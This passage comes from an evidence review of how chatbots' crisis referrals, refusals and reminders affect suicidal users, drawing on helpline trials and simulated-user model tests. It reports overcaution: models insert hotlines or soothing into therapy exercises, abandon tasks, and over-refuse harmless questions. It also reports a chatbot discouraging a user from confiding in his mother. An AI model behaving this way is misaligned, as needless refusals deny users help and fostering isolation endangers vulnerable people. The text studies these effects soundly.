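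Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services that fitted their country and their problem. In the control group nothing more happened, and users went on using the app. In the treatment group, the app's bot asked how likely they were to try the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely", and the bot let them carry on. The others got a menu of possible reasons for not using the services:

| Reason | Share choosing it |
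|---|---|
| I just want to chat | 53.1% |
| I don't want the police called | 42.5% |
| My thoughts are too intense | 30.7% |
| I don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| I don't have a phone | 13.7% |

Tapping a reason displayed two or three sentences that acknowledged the worry and corrected any misconception behind it. Users who feared the police, for example, read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. The researchers left out one of the most common reasons, that the user was not really in danger. They could not tell whether such a user was mistaken, and they worried that contradicting the user would feel dismissive.

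At least five hours later, the app asked users whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who replied, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said yes, a relative increase of 23% (interval 3% to 46%).

Since both groups saw the list of services, the trial does not test a referral against no referral. It shows that a short exchange after a referral can lead more people to say they used it. Chatbot developers could easily copy this, but the evidence has several weaknesses:

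- Only 652 people, 41.3% of those flagged, answered the follow-up. If everyone who did not reply had ignored the services, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra user of crisis services for every 23 people flagged. People at high risk were slightly less likely to reply.
- The outcome is the user's own report. The bot had just encouraged the treatment group to use the services, so some of them may have said yes to please it.
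- The treatment had two parts, the question about likelihood and the information about barriers. Users who read about more barriers were no more likely to use the services, so the question alone may have produced the effect.
- Using a crisis service is a proxy measure, and the trial did not record distress or self-harm afterwards.

About three quarters of users in the follow-up rated the bot as good at helping them, and ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. A company that judged the two versions by user ratings would have missed the difference in reported use of crisis services.

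### How accurate the flags were

The 64% sensitivity and 98% specificity in the earlier worked example come from a test on more than 10,000 posts. Trained coders had decided which posts described a crisis, so the figures measure how well the classifier agreed with people reading the same text, not how well it identified people who went on to harm themselves. On the live app, three human moderators also checked any crisis flag with a classifier confidence below 95%, usually within two minutes.

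Jaroszewski and colleagues expected about one flag in ten to be wrong in the trial, as in the test sample, but the true share was probably higher. If a proportion *p* of the users who posted were in crisis, then at its error rates the classifier would flag 0.64*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) of all users who posted. Setting this equal to the observed 5.4% gives a *p* of about 5.5%, so about 35% of the flags were false positives. This estimate is rough, because some users posted more than once and the moderators should have removed some of the errors.

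The users' own answers are also unreliable. When the bot contacted them, 281 of the 1,580 (18%) said the app had misclassified them, and another 264 (17%) said they had been writing about someone else. Yet of the users who said they were misclassified and who answered the follow-up, 41% reported trying a crisis service, about the same share as in the whole control group. Some may have denied a real crisis because they feared the consequences. Others may have tried a service only because it was on the screen. A company that relied on users to correct false positives would therefore sometimes withdraw help from people who needed it.

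### The Dutch helpline trial

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people a month complete it, and 70% score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts. Fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) tested whether an approach based on Koko's would help.

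The trial enrolled 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and did not expect to contact the helpline. Each chose a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems were not serious enough. The control group then read general advice, while the intervention group read a message that addressed their reason and quoted counsellors and someone who had once sought help. At the end, everyone could click either "exit" or "helpline".

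Of those who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group pressed the helpline button. The interval around this difference includes modest effects in either direction. The tailored message did increase how likely people said they were to contact the helpline later, from 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, and slightly increased their satisfaction with the self-test. The intervention would have looked like a success if the researchers had measured only intentions or satisfaction. It may still have led some people to call another day, but the researchers could not check because the helpline is anonymous. In addition, 37% of participants dropped out before the end of the trial, and dropout was somewhat higher in the intervention group.

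The two trials may not conflict. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say how likely they were to make contact and what was holding them back, whereas in the Koko trial only the treatment group got such questions. If the questions cause the effect and the reassuring text adds little, Koko's treatment group would do better than its control group, but the Dutch treatment group would not. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

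Together the trials also give a rough idea of how many people use a hotline referral.

| Who got the referral | What they did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Koko control group, those who answered the follow-up | Said they had tried a crisis service | 39.8% |
| Koko control group, counting everyone who did not reply as a no | Said they had tried a crisis service | 16.1% |
| Ordinary visitors taking the Dutch self-test | Opened the page about contacting the helpline | under 10% |
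| Dutch trial control group, those who finished | Pressed the helpline button | 35.7% |

Most people do not follow up on a referral, at least not straight away. The format of the referral may matter a good deal. Dutch participants with little intention of making contact pressed a helpline button far more often than ordinary visitors opened the contact page, perhaps because the trial ended with a plain choice between two buttons, though study volunteers may also be more cooperative than other visitors. In the Koko control group, about three times as many people reported using a text line as reported using a telephone hotline, which fits with the large number of users who just wanted to chat.

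### Billboards and television advertisements

A billboard about suicide is like a scripted response because everyone sees the same few words. Three experiments in Minnesota tested the wording of a real campaign. The original billboard read "Prevent suicide. Treat depression." and told people to see their doctor. The campaign's 30-second television advertisement described the symptoms of depression and said that it is treatable.

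In *Suicide Prevention with Adolescents*, Klimes-Dougan, Lee and Houri (2009) randomly assigned 426 adolescents to see the billboard, the advertisement or nothing. The advertisement taught them something about depression. Those who saw the billboard were less favourable to seeking help and agreed more with unhealthy ways of coping, such as keeping depression to oneself. The concern was greatest for adolescents who already had depressive or suicidal symptoms. In *Suicide Prevention Public Service Announcements*, Klimes-Dougan and Lee (2010) largely replicated the result with 279 young adults. Those who saw the billboard were less likely to endorse seeking help than those who saw nothing.

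These experiments did not show whether the problem was billboards in general or this one in particular. Klimes-Dougan, Wright and Klingbeil (2016), in *Suicide Prevention Public Service Announcements Impact Help-Seeking Attitudes*, therefore compared the original billboard with one that differed only in its wording, "Stop depression from taking another life". Among 785 students, average support for seeking help was 2.64 on a scale from 0 to 4 with the original wording, 2.81 with the new wording and 2.83 with the television advertisement. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the new wording scored 0.15 points higher than the original, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers found no difference in unhealthy coping or distress. This time they also found no sign that students with a history of depression or suicide attempts reacted worse.

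The difference between the two billboards is small but plausible, and it suggests that a few words can change how people respond. The experiments are much weaker evidence that a billboard harms anyone. The students looked at a projected image for five seconds and filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards. The questions about seeking help were mostly about what they would do for a suicidal friend, so the answers are little guide to what a suicidal student would do. The 2016 analysis also left out the group that saw nothing, so it cannot show whether the new wording is better than no billboard.

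Evidence from real campaigns is more encouraging. *Suicide Prevention Media Campaigns* (Pirkis, Rossetto and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 20 studies, including the three from Minnesota. In one, helpline calls rose in six cities with a campaign but not in four without one. In another, calls rose during a campaign, fell during a four-month break and rose again when the campaign resumed. Two studies, one of Montreal police officers and one of districts in Nagoya, Japan, were large enough to examine suicides, and both found fewer after the campaigns. None of these studies randomized who saw the campaign, and the reviewers warn that unsuccessful campaigns may have gone unpublished. Still, five seconds of exposure in a classroom is not enough evidence to conclude that publicising a helpline deters people from calling it.

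### Warnings before distressing material

Trigger warnings, which alert people to upsetting material ahead, are closer to a chatbot's disclaimers than to its referrals. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, pooled the experiments on them. The warnings did not change how distressed people felt at the material, but they reliably made people more distressed while waiting for it. They did not consistently lead people to avoid the material, and under some conditions may have made them more likely to look. This is decent evidence that a warning does not prepare people emotionally. However, a few moments of unease are a minor harm, and we can infer little from these results about messages that direct someone to help.

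### What is known about referral messages

None of the trials compared a hotline referral with no referral among people in crisis, so they cannot show whether the standard chatbot message helps or harms on balance. The campaign studies give some reason to expect that more people will call a hotline if they are shown its number. It would therefore be unwise to remove referrals because of the billboard experiments or the outreach trial, which tested other things.

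There is better evidence that the details of these messages matter. Changing one line on a billboard shifted attitudes slightly, and a short exchange after a list of services apparently led more people to use them. The second finding matters more for chatbots, because many of them give a hotline number and then steer away from the subject. Yet the most common reason Koko users gave for not calling was "I just want to chat". A chatbot could give the number and keep talking, but it is unclear whether that would lead more people to call or leave them content to stay with the chatbot.

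It is also unclear whether people at the highest risk react differently. In the 2009 study, the billboard seemed worse for vulnerable adolescents than for others, but the 2016 experiment found no such difference among students. The outreach and Koko trials also found no difference, though most of their subgroups were too small to rule one out.

Most of these studies measured attitudes, intentions, clicks or reported use of services. Researchers often assume that self-harm will fall as these improve, but that did not happen in the outreach trial. More people took up skills training than care management (39% against 31%), so choosing between the two programmes by initial uptake would have favoured the one with more self-harm.

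## How a chatbot's safety response could harm the person it is meant to protect

Researchers have proposed several ways a refusal, a hotline number or a reminder could leave a chatbot user worse off. Most are informed guesses, but they are useful because a trial can only detect a harm its designers thought to measure. Criminologists learned this from the Cambridge-Somerville study, where they had to look for the causes of the harm about thirty years after the programme ended.

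### Explaining a harm after the fact

Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, lists the explanations that Joan McCord first suggested:

- The counsellors' values clashed with those the boys had grown up with, and the conflict later made them ill.
- The boys came to depend on help and resented losing it.
- The programme raised their hopes for adult life, and adult life disappointed them.
- Getting help taught the boys to see themselves as people who needed it, an effect sociologists call labelling.

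McCord later added deviancy training, in which boys at summer camp encouraged one another's bragging about breaking rules.

In 1981 she tested her first four explanations against the men's questionnaires and found some support only for raised hopes, because the treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. This evidence is weak, because only 29% of the treated men had white-collar or professional jobs, compared with 43% of the control men, so their job dissatisfaction may have come from having worse jobs. Nobody had measured the boys' hopes, dependence or self-image while the programme was running. Zane, Welsh and Zimmerman (2016) reviewed the leading explanations in *Examining the Iatrogenic Effects of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* and concluded that no single one accounts for the harm.

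Recent school programmes provide more direct evidence for labelling. In *The unintended consequences of targeted school interventions*, Evans describes pupils in South Wales who took their referral to a course in social and emotional skills as a sign that the school did not really accept them. Other pupils were proud of the referral, because being uncontrollable earned them respect among their friends.

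### Writing the harms down first

Evans also describes the Young People's Development Programme, which offered education and support to English teenagers at risk of drug misuse, pregnancy or exclusion from school. Girls who took part reported more pregnancies than girls in the comparison group. The evaluators suspected that labelling was a cause but had not planned to measure it. The study was also not randomized, so the girls who joined may have been at higher risk to begin with.

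That experience led the public health researcher Bonell and colleagues to propose "dark logic" models. Evaluators often draw a logic model, a diagram that runs from what a programme provides, through what participants do with it, to the intended benefit. A dark logic model similarly traces the routes to harm, and evaluators draw it before the trial so they can measure each step. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, a protocol for a trial of volunteer health champions, lists three ways of finding such routes, all of which would work for chatbots.

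- Evaluators can ask how people might respond to the rules and incentives around a programme. The English programme had recruitment targets, so some providers filled places with pupils whom schools sent during lesson time. A chatbot company that judges its safety team by the number of referrals may similarly end up with an oversensitive detector.
- They can compare the programme with similar ones that helped or harmed. For a crisis message, these would include the Koko trial and the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial.
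- They can ask people who know the setting, such as hotline staff and users who have received a referral.

The table lists six ways a chatbot's safety response could harm the user. Almost any intervention could do harm in some imaginable way, so listing a harm here does not mean it is likely. Each proposed way also needs an observation that would count as evidence against it.

| Safety response | What the user might think or do | How harm would follow |
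|---|---|---|
| Abrupt refusal | Feels rejected and ashamed | Distress rises and the user stops seeking help |
| Referral after a disclosure | Learns not to mention suicidal thoughts | Nobody notices when the danger grows |
| Refusal of a topic | Takes the conversation elsewhere | A less careful chatbot or forum makes things worse |
| Non-human reminder | Dwells on having no human confidant | Loneliness deepens |
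| Referral to a service the user cannot or will not use | Concludes that no help exists | Hopelessness grows |
| Any interruption | Breaks off a conversation that was helping | The user loses the benefit |

### Rejection and shame

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, coined the term *abrupt refusal secondary harm* for the psychological harm that results when safety rules make a chatbot suddenly end an emotional conversation. On their account, the user has confided in the chatbot and come to feel safe with it. Then a stock message such as "I can't continue this conversation" replaces the warm replies, and the user feels abandoned when steady support matters most. The user then trusts the chatbot less and may also give up on human help. Ni and Yang accept that chatbots must sometimes refuse, but object to the way they do it.

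Some evidence about chatbots supports the early steps. Ni and Yang describe a post on the social network RedNote by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. They also cite interviews in which users called such refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling". Many users of Replika, a companion app, felt sad after an update seemed to change their companion's personality, according to *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*. A sudden change in a chatbot's manner can therefore upset people, at least for a while.

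The later steps, from hurt feelings to avoiding help and being in greater danger, are based on an analogy with counselling. Therapists consider it unethical to end treatment without preparing the client, because the client may feel abandoned and stop trusting therapists. Ni and Yang acknowledge that a chatbot, unlike a therapist, doesn't agree on goals with the user and isn't professionally accountable, and they call the pathway a heuristic that needs testing. Some users may also be less hurt by an automatic message than most clients would be by a therapist ending treatment.

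Abrupt endings may also have become less common. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down every referral. Fourteen of the chatbots each offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies to these refusals. The exceptions were the three that kept recommending outside help the longest. However, the researchers used the models directly, without the extra filters that consumer apps may add.

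Ni and Yang propose a remedy, the Compassionate Completion Standard, which spreads a refusal over several messages. The chatbot explains its safety rules before any crisis arises. When a rule applies, the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings, explains the limit in plain language, and makes clear that the limit comes from its own design and is not the user's fault. It then offers two to four options, such as a breathing exercise or a message to a friend, and helps the user plan the next step.

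A trial could give flagged users the same limit and the same hotline number, either all at once or in these stages. If Ni and Yang are right, users who got the abrupt version should feel more rejected and later be more distressed or less willing to seek help. If the hurt feelings were gone by the next morning, the result would support only the first half of the theory. Ni and Yang also want trials to check whether the gentler, staged version prolongs dangerous conversations.

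McCord's idea of dependence followed by withdrawal also suggests that a refusal should hurt most after weeks of intimate conversation. If dependence is what makes a refusal painful, developers could make the chatbot less of a confidant from the start instead of changing its refusals.

### Holding back or going elsewhere

Someone who mentions suicide and gets a stock referral may work out which words triggered it and avoid them next time. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teenager who opens up for the first time, finds the templated reply invalidating and is less likely to seek support again. A referral could have the same effect on users who feel it labels them as a case to pass on.

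Some users hold back when discussing their problems with chatbots, but not necessarily because of referrals. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, one user cites privacy in advising others "to avoid discussing your deeper issues too openly". Privacy concerns could also silence users who have never seen a safety message.

Researchers would have to measure distress outside the chat, for instance with a monthly questionnaire, to tell whether users had recovered or were hiding their distress. Suppose users randomly assigned to the standard referral later wrote about suicide less often than a comparison group. If they reported as many suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire as the comparison group did, they had learned to hide them from the chatbot, but if they reported fewer, the referral had helped. The company would see the same fall in flagged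 conversations in its own logs either way, and might be tempted to report it as a success.

Other users may leave for a chatbot with fewer safeguards or a forum that encourages self-harm. They would not have to search long for a different response. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, some chatbots stopped recommending outside help after the user's first "no", while others still recommended it after the tenth. These tests do not show whether users look for alternatives. The refusal would have helped if the user closed the app and woke a flatmate, and perhaps if looking elsewhere took so long that the urge passed. A company's records end when a user leaves, so researchers would have to follow people across services to learn where they go and how they fare.

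### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

In an opinion paper in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticised laws that require non-human reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, which makes four main points:

- Reminders correct a mistake that attached users rarely make. In several studies, people in relationships with chatbots knew that their companions were not human and became attached anyway.
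- People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or tease them. A reminder could encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment.
- Some users take real comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is not a person. A reminder may make them feel more alone.
- In the most extreme case, a user might want to leave this world to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message.

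The claim that reminders achieve nothing is hard to reconcile with the claims that they do harm. If a reminder has no effect because users already know the information, it should not make them lonelier or more inclined to confide in the chatbot either. To do harm, it must make users dwell on something they already know, and that might also help some of them, such as someone about to cancel dinner with a friend to stay in the chat.

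Studies of chatbot users support the claim that people knowingly become attached to machines. The claim that confiding deepens attachment draws on decades of research into self-disclosure. The two researchers infer the further step, that a reminder could lead to despair. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo expresses concern about two teenagers who talked regularly with chatbots before they died. Both had written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community whose members hope to move to other realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that it is unclear whether the teenagers' interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles led to both.

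A trial could vary when and how often a chatbot reminds users that it is not human, then measure their mood straight afterwards and their loneliness some weeks later. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to be most harmful when a lonely user is looking for company. If reminders upset these users no more than they upset people asking for homework help, that would be evidence against their view. A trial of ordinary size would be too small to detect an effect on suicide.

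### Unusable referrals and interrupted conversations

Some users will not call a hotline, and others have nowhere private to call from. Many Koko users did not want the police called. One person whom Tang and colleagues interviewed distrusts 988 because it once checked their location. If a chatbot offers such users only a hotline, they may conclude that the help is not meant for them. The raised expectations McCord described could add to the harm if a message promises immediate support and the caller is then put on hold.

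The Koko and Dutch trials suggested that most people do not follow up on a referral straight away. They may be missing real help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research that helplines reduce the immediate risk for people who call. An unused number may still do no harm, since people can ignore it. If it does cause harm, the harm should be concentrated among users with no service they are willing and able to use, and it should shrink when the chatbot suggests one that suits them. Chatbots rarely find out what would suit a user. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, only 173 of the 8,818 replies urging outside help (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

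When a safety response interrupts a conversation, the harm depends on how much the conversation was helping. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, they texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Interrupting the chatbot conversations would probably have done these students little harm. The result is weaker evidence about someone who is calming down from a panic at three in the morning, with no other student to text. Researchers could interrupt a random selection of low-risk emotional conversations and not the rest. If the interrupted users felt as well the next day as the others, the conversations were probably not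 doing much good.

### Whether referrals protect users or companies

Kaveladze and colleagues argue that some chatbots handle crises in ways that mainly limit their developers' liability. These chatbots readily answer a question about feeling less sad, but respond to a question about dying with a refusal or a standard hotline referral. This protects users from bad advice, but it also withdraws support from people who may have no other source of it, which Kaveladze and colleagues call unacceptable.

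They would prefer chatbots to act like the teachers, religious leaders and peers whom suicide-prevention programmes train as community helpers to notice warning signs. A chatbot in this role would ask directly about risk, stay supportive while making a referral, and help the user rehearse a call or write a safety plan. Governments could offer legal protection to developers who follow agreed guidelines.

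The incentive Kaveladze and colleagues describe is plausible, because a family can sue over what a chatbot told a suicidal person but would struggle to prove that a hotline number drove someone to despair. However, the researchers infer the motive from how the systems behave and cite no internal company documents. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending outside help sooner, so recent models are not simply avoiding the subject more. Nearly every first reply still contained a referral, which is consistent with companies doing little more than the law requires.

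Even if fear of lawsuits explains a referral, that isn't evidence that the referral harms anyone, because a message that lawyers insisted on can still save a life. The critics disclose that seven of the 14 authors work or recently worked for Microsoft, which makes chatbots and could benefit from legal protection, and that two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention. These ties don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to test the community-helper design as strictly as the one it would replace.

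### The case for handing over

A conversation may go badly even without a safety response, though most of these pathways assume it would have gone well. According to court filings quoted in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a user named Raine told ChatGPT that he wanted to tell his mother how he felt, and ChatGPT replied that it was "wise to avoid opening up to your mother". Raine later died by suicide. Even a hotline number given coldly would at least have directed him to a person.

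Dohnány and colleagues, in *Technological folie à deux*, explain how such conversations could get worse. A user voices a hopeless belief, and an agreeable chatbot affirms it. The user becomes more certain and states it more strongly, and the chatbot then affirms the stronger version. Meanwhile, the user feels closer to the chatbot and withdraws from other people.

There is some evidence among children for a similar process called deviancy training. Gottfredson found that even the most effective group leaders in after-school programmes sometimes rewarded pupils' approving talk about bad behaviour. Where leaders did this, pupils in the programme came to see illegal and violent behaviour as more common and acceptable among their peers than control pupils did. A chatbot responding to despair differs from a youth leader responding to talk of delinquency, but its warmth could also strengthen what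 it responds to.

Continued conversation could also deepen dependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users, in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, such as withdrawal symptoms. A separate survey of 404 people found that longer sessions were associated with problematic use, which was itself associated with loneliness. Neither survey shows that chatbots cause loneliness, since lonely people may talk to them for longer. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots that stopped referring users elsewhere sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). Community helpers learn to connect the person to other people instead.

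Clinicians have practical reasons for preferring a handover. A chatbot usually cannot check that a user is safe or send help. OpenAI has conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so they may be least dependable when a suicidal user has been talking to a chatbot for hours. A mistake then can be fatal, whereas most people recover from a curt message. The clinicians Tang and colleagues interviewed recognised that being given only a hotline number can feel like the AI "hanging up", but they thought crisis support from a chatbot was riskier.

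These are strong reasons to direct people in crisis to human help early, but they don't justify doing it curtly. Kaveladze and colleagues agree that human support is more reliable, that chatbots should recommend emergency care even when the user objects, and that younger children need stricter safeguards.

The main disagreement is about whether a supportive conversation, continued after the chatbot gives a hotline number, leads users towards other people, as Kaveladze and colleagues expect, or replaces them, as their opponents fear. A trial could compare continued conversation with a quick handover by counting how many users contact a friend, a hotline or a clinician over the following week. If fewer did so when the chatbot kept talking, the case for a quick handover would be much stronger, even if users preferred the longer conversation.

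## Tests of AI models with simulated users

Whether a protective behaviour harms people depends partly on how often chatbots produce it and in which conversations. To measure this without putting people in distress at risk, researchers write an imaginary user's messages or have a second AI model play the user, then score the chatbot's replies against a list of criteria. Because there can be thousands of replies, most teams use other AI models to score them. Researchers have concluded from some of these tests that chatbots are too protective and from others that they are not protective enough, and the same reply can support both conclusions.

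### Interrupted exposure therapy

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested models as therapists in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. People with this disorder tend to avoid reminders of the trauma, which brings relief but keeps them from learning that they can bear the memory. In an exposure session, the patient therefore relives the event aloud, while the therapist says little beyond asking now and then how distressed the patient feels. They discuss what it meant afterwards. A therapist who soothes the patient halfway through ends the distress early, which rewards the avoidance the treatment is meant to undo.

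The researchers took 250 moments from synthetic therapy conversations, and GPT-5.4 sorted them by severity. Four models each wrote the therapist's next reply. Three other AI models judged whether the reply acknowledged the patient's distress and whether it was therapeutically appropriate, meaning that a therapist following the treatment manual might have said it. The models almost always acknowledged the distress, with average scores from 0.91 to 1.00. Appropriateness varied much more:

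| Model | Routine (12 scenarios) | Distress (57) | Crisis-adjacent (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

In one scenario, a patient is reliving a car crash, frozen in front of oncoming traffic and shaking. The reference reply, which represents good practice, is just "SUDS level?", a request for a distress rating. Gemini's reply tells the patient to notice their feet pressing against the floor, says "you are safe in this present moment", suggests a slow breath, and recommends emergency services or a crisis line if the patient can't stay safe. This would be sensible advice for someone having a panic attack alone. In the session, it draws the patient out of the memory, and the mention of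 a crisis line suggests that a planned part of the treatment has become an emergency. A patient who always got such replies might never stay with the memory long enough to find that the fear subsides.

The judges objected most often to this kind of soothing. Gemini also sometimes mistook a memory for a current event, and told a patient who was recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. The judges raised 274 flags for crisis resources added to an exercise that did not call for them: 139 for Gemini, 83 for Qwen, 50 for GPT-OSS and 2 for Sonnet. These numbers apparently count each judge's verdict separately, because the average scores would not otherwise fit the total number of flags. If so, the flags represent between 93 and 274 of the 1,000 replies.

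### How far the exposure results can be trusted

The steep fall at the highest severity rests on six scenarios. Three judges scored each one, so each model got 18 verdicts, and the gap between 0.22 and 0.33 is two verdicts. It's also unclear whether the patients in these scenarios were in danger. The category is meant for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but it includes the hostage scene, and the paper's excerpt from that scene mentions neither. GPT-5.4 may have made the same mistake as Gemini when it sorted the scenarios. If a patient did reveal a plan to die during an exposure session, the therapist should depart from the manual by stopping the exercise and asking about it. The 175 crisis-adjacent scenarios are a better basis for the claim. Three of the four models did noticeably worse there than in milder scenarios.

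The judges often disagreed about what was appropriate, with a kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For the same replies, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. Suhas BN and colleagues think Opus recognised the exposure exercise, while GPT-5.4 scored the replies as if they came from an ordinary supportive chat. That may be true, but no clinician scored any replies, so neither judge can be checked against an expert. On false reassurance, the judges agreed no more than chance would produce. This matters because Sonnet got by far the best scores even though 34% of its replies used the phrase "you are safe", which the researchers regard as a violation of the protocol.

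The title's claim about safety training goes further than the experiment supports. All four models had been through such training, and the researchers did not compare them with a model that had not. They blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to write replies that people rate highly. Raters plausibly prefer comforting replies, but a model could also have picked up the habit from the many comforting conversations in its training text. Sonnet was flagged only twice, so a model can have safety training and still rarely insert a hotline. Researchers could test the claim by giving the same scenarios to one model before and after its safety training.

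The second half of the study used cognitive restructuring, an exercise in which a therapist challenges a client's unhelpful thought and offers a more balanced one. On 146 ordinary exercises, all four models did well and almost never added safety messages. The researchers then took 29 exercises about matters such as housework and sleep, and added a line in which the client mentions thoughts of self-harm. GPT-OSS left nearly 30% of these exercises incomplete, sometimes stopping mid-sentence. Suhas BN and colleagues suspect it was avoiding the subject, though a technical fault could have the same effect. Sonnet usually finished the exercise but added safety content in nine of the 29, typically acknowledging the self-harm at the start and asking about safety at the end.

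The study counts Sonnet's additions as interference and praises Qwen and Gemini, which carried on with no safety message at all. Many clinicians would take the opposite view, since a client who has just mentioned self-harm should expect a therapist to ask about it. The results also undermine the paper's claim that the models rank the same way in both therapies. Sonnet was the least intrusive model in exposure therapy and the most intrusive here, while Qwen and Gemini went the other way. (The paper's summary table supports the claim only by giving Sonnet 0.33 for appropriateness at the highest severity, where its main table has 0.72.)

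The study is good evidence that some models offer comfort and crisis hotline numbers where an exposure therapist would not, but weak evidence that safety training is the cause. It included no patients, so it could not measure whether these responses help or harm them.

### Whether chatbots stay in the conversation

A chatbot can also leave users alone with a problem without refusing to talk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues, a team of AI safety researchers and therapists, looked for this in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They recruited 43 clinicians and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one message at a time. The clinicians worded each disclosure themselves and recorded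 what the model did in its reply.

Nearly all of the 829 replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. Only 41% named a specific service, and 14% invited the client to say more about the problem. These invitations became rarer as the conversation continued. If the seventh message disclosed self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% (interval 0.1% to 3.5%), about a sixth of the chance at the first message.

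Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal in response to risk. But the clients disclosed one more risk with every message, and the study had no comparison conversations about harmless subjects, so the length of the conversation alone could explain the decline. The model also became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on, which doesn't look like withdrawal. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo's training data and code, so other researchers could investigate what causes the behaviour.

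More recent chatbots seem less likely to withdraw. In the 2,550 conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran with their scripted suicidal user, most chatbots offered to keep talking after the user refused a referral. They differed in how long they kept recommending outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of a possible ten refusals. Chatbots persisted for only about 1.3 more refusals when users said they intended to act than when users wished they would not wake up.

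How persistently a chatbot recommended outside help was a poor guide to how often it asked whether the user was safe. After refusing help for the last time, the scripted user changed the subject to medieval history. Gemini 3.7 Flash brought up outside help again in 99% of these conversations, but asked whether the user was safe in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna was also persistent, and asked in 91% of its replies. The Claude models seldom repeated a referral, but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for two countries. When the user said they would rather keep talking, it replied "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" and asked about their safety.

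Testing only the first reply would have missed all these differences, because it nearly always contained a referral. It's harder to say which chatbot did best, since dropping the referral after one "no" could lead to a death, but repeating it ten times could drive the user away. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has tested how a chatbot should respond when someone refuses a referral.

### Teaching a model to refuse better

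If blunt refusals are the problem, developers could try to train models to refuse better. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 example refusals based on methods such as psychological first aid. Each one declines supportively, suggests a small step the user can take, refers them to a service and ends with encouragement. The researchers matched these refusals to 8,019 risky requests about suicide, drugs, weapons and violence against others. They then tried two ways of getting Qwen 3.5 27B to answer in this style.

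| | Ordinary instructions | Detailed instructions | Training on the 14 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that refuse | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Replies that refer to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Relevance to the user's message (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |

An AI judge scored replies written under detailed instructions 28% higher overall than replies written under ordinary ones. Much of that gain was to be expected, because the instructions told the model to refer users to services and the judge awarded marks for doing so. The trained model refused and referred users almost perfectly, but its replies became less relevant. It treated some factual or harmless questions as crises and sometimes mistook the victim of a crime for the perpetrator. It had learned something close to a scripted response, with 14 answers for thousands of different requests.

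Tests on other requests showed a different trade-off. The detailed instructions raised the refusal rate from 12% to 24% for questions that sound dangerous but are safe, such as those about "killing" a computer process. They also raised it from 63% to 79% for similarly worded requests that were unsafe. Barmina and colleagues say that higher scores do not show that users are safer, and that finding out would require a study with people.

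### Tests that find too little protection

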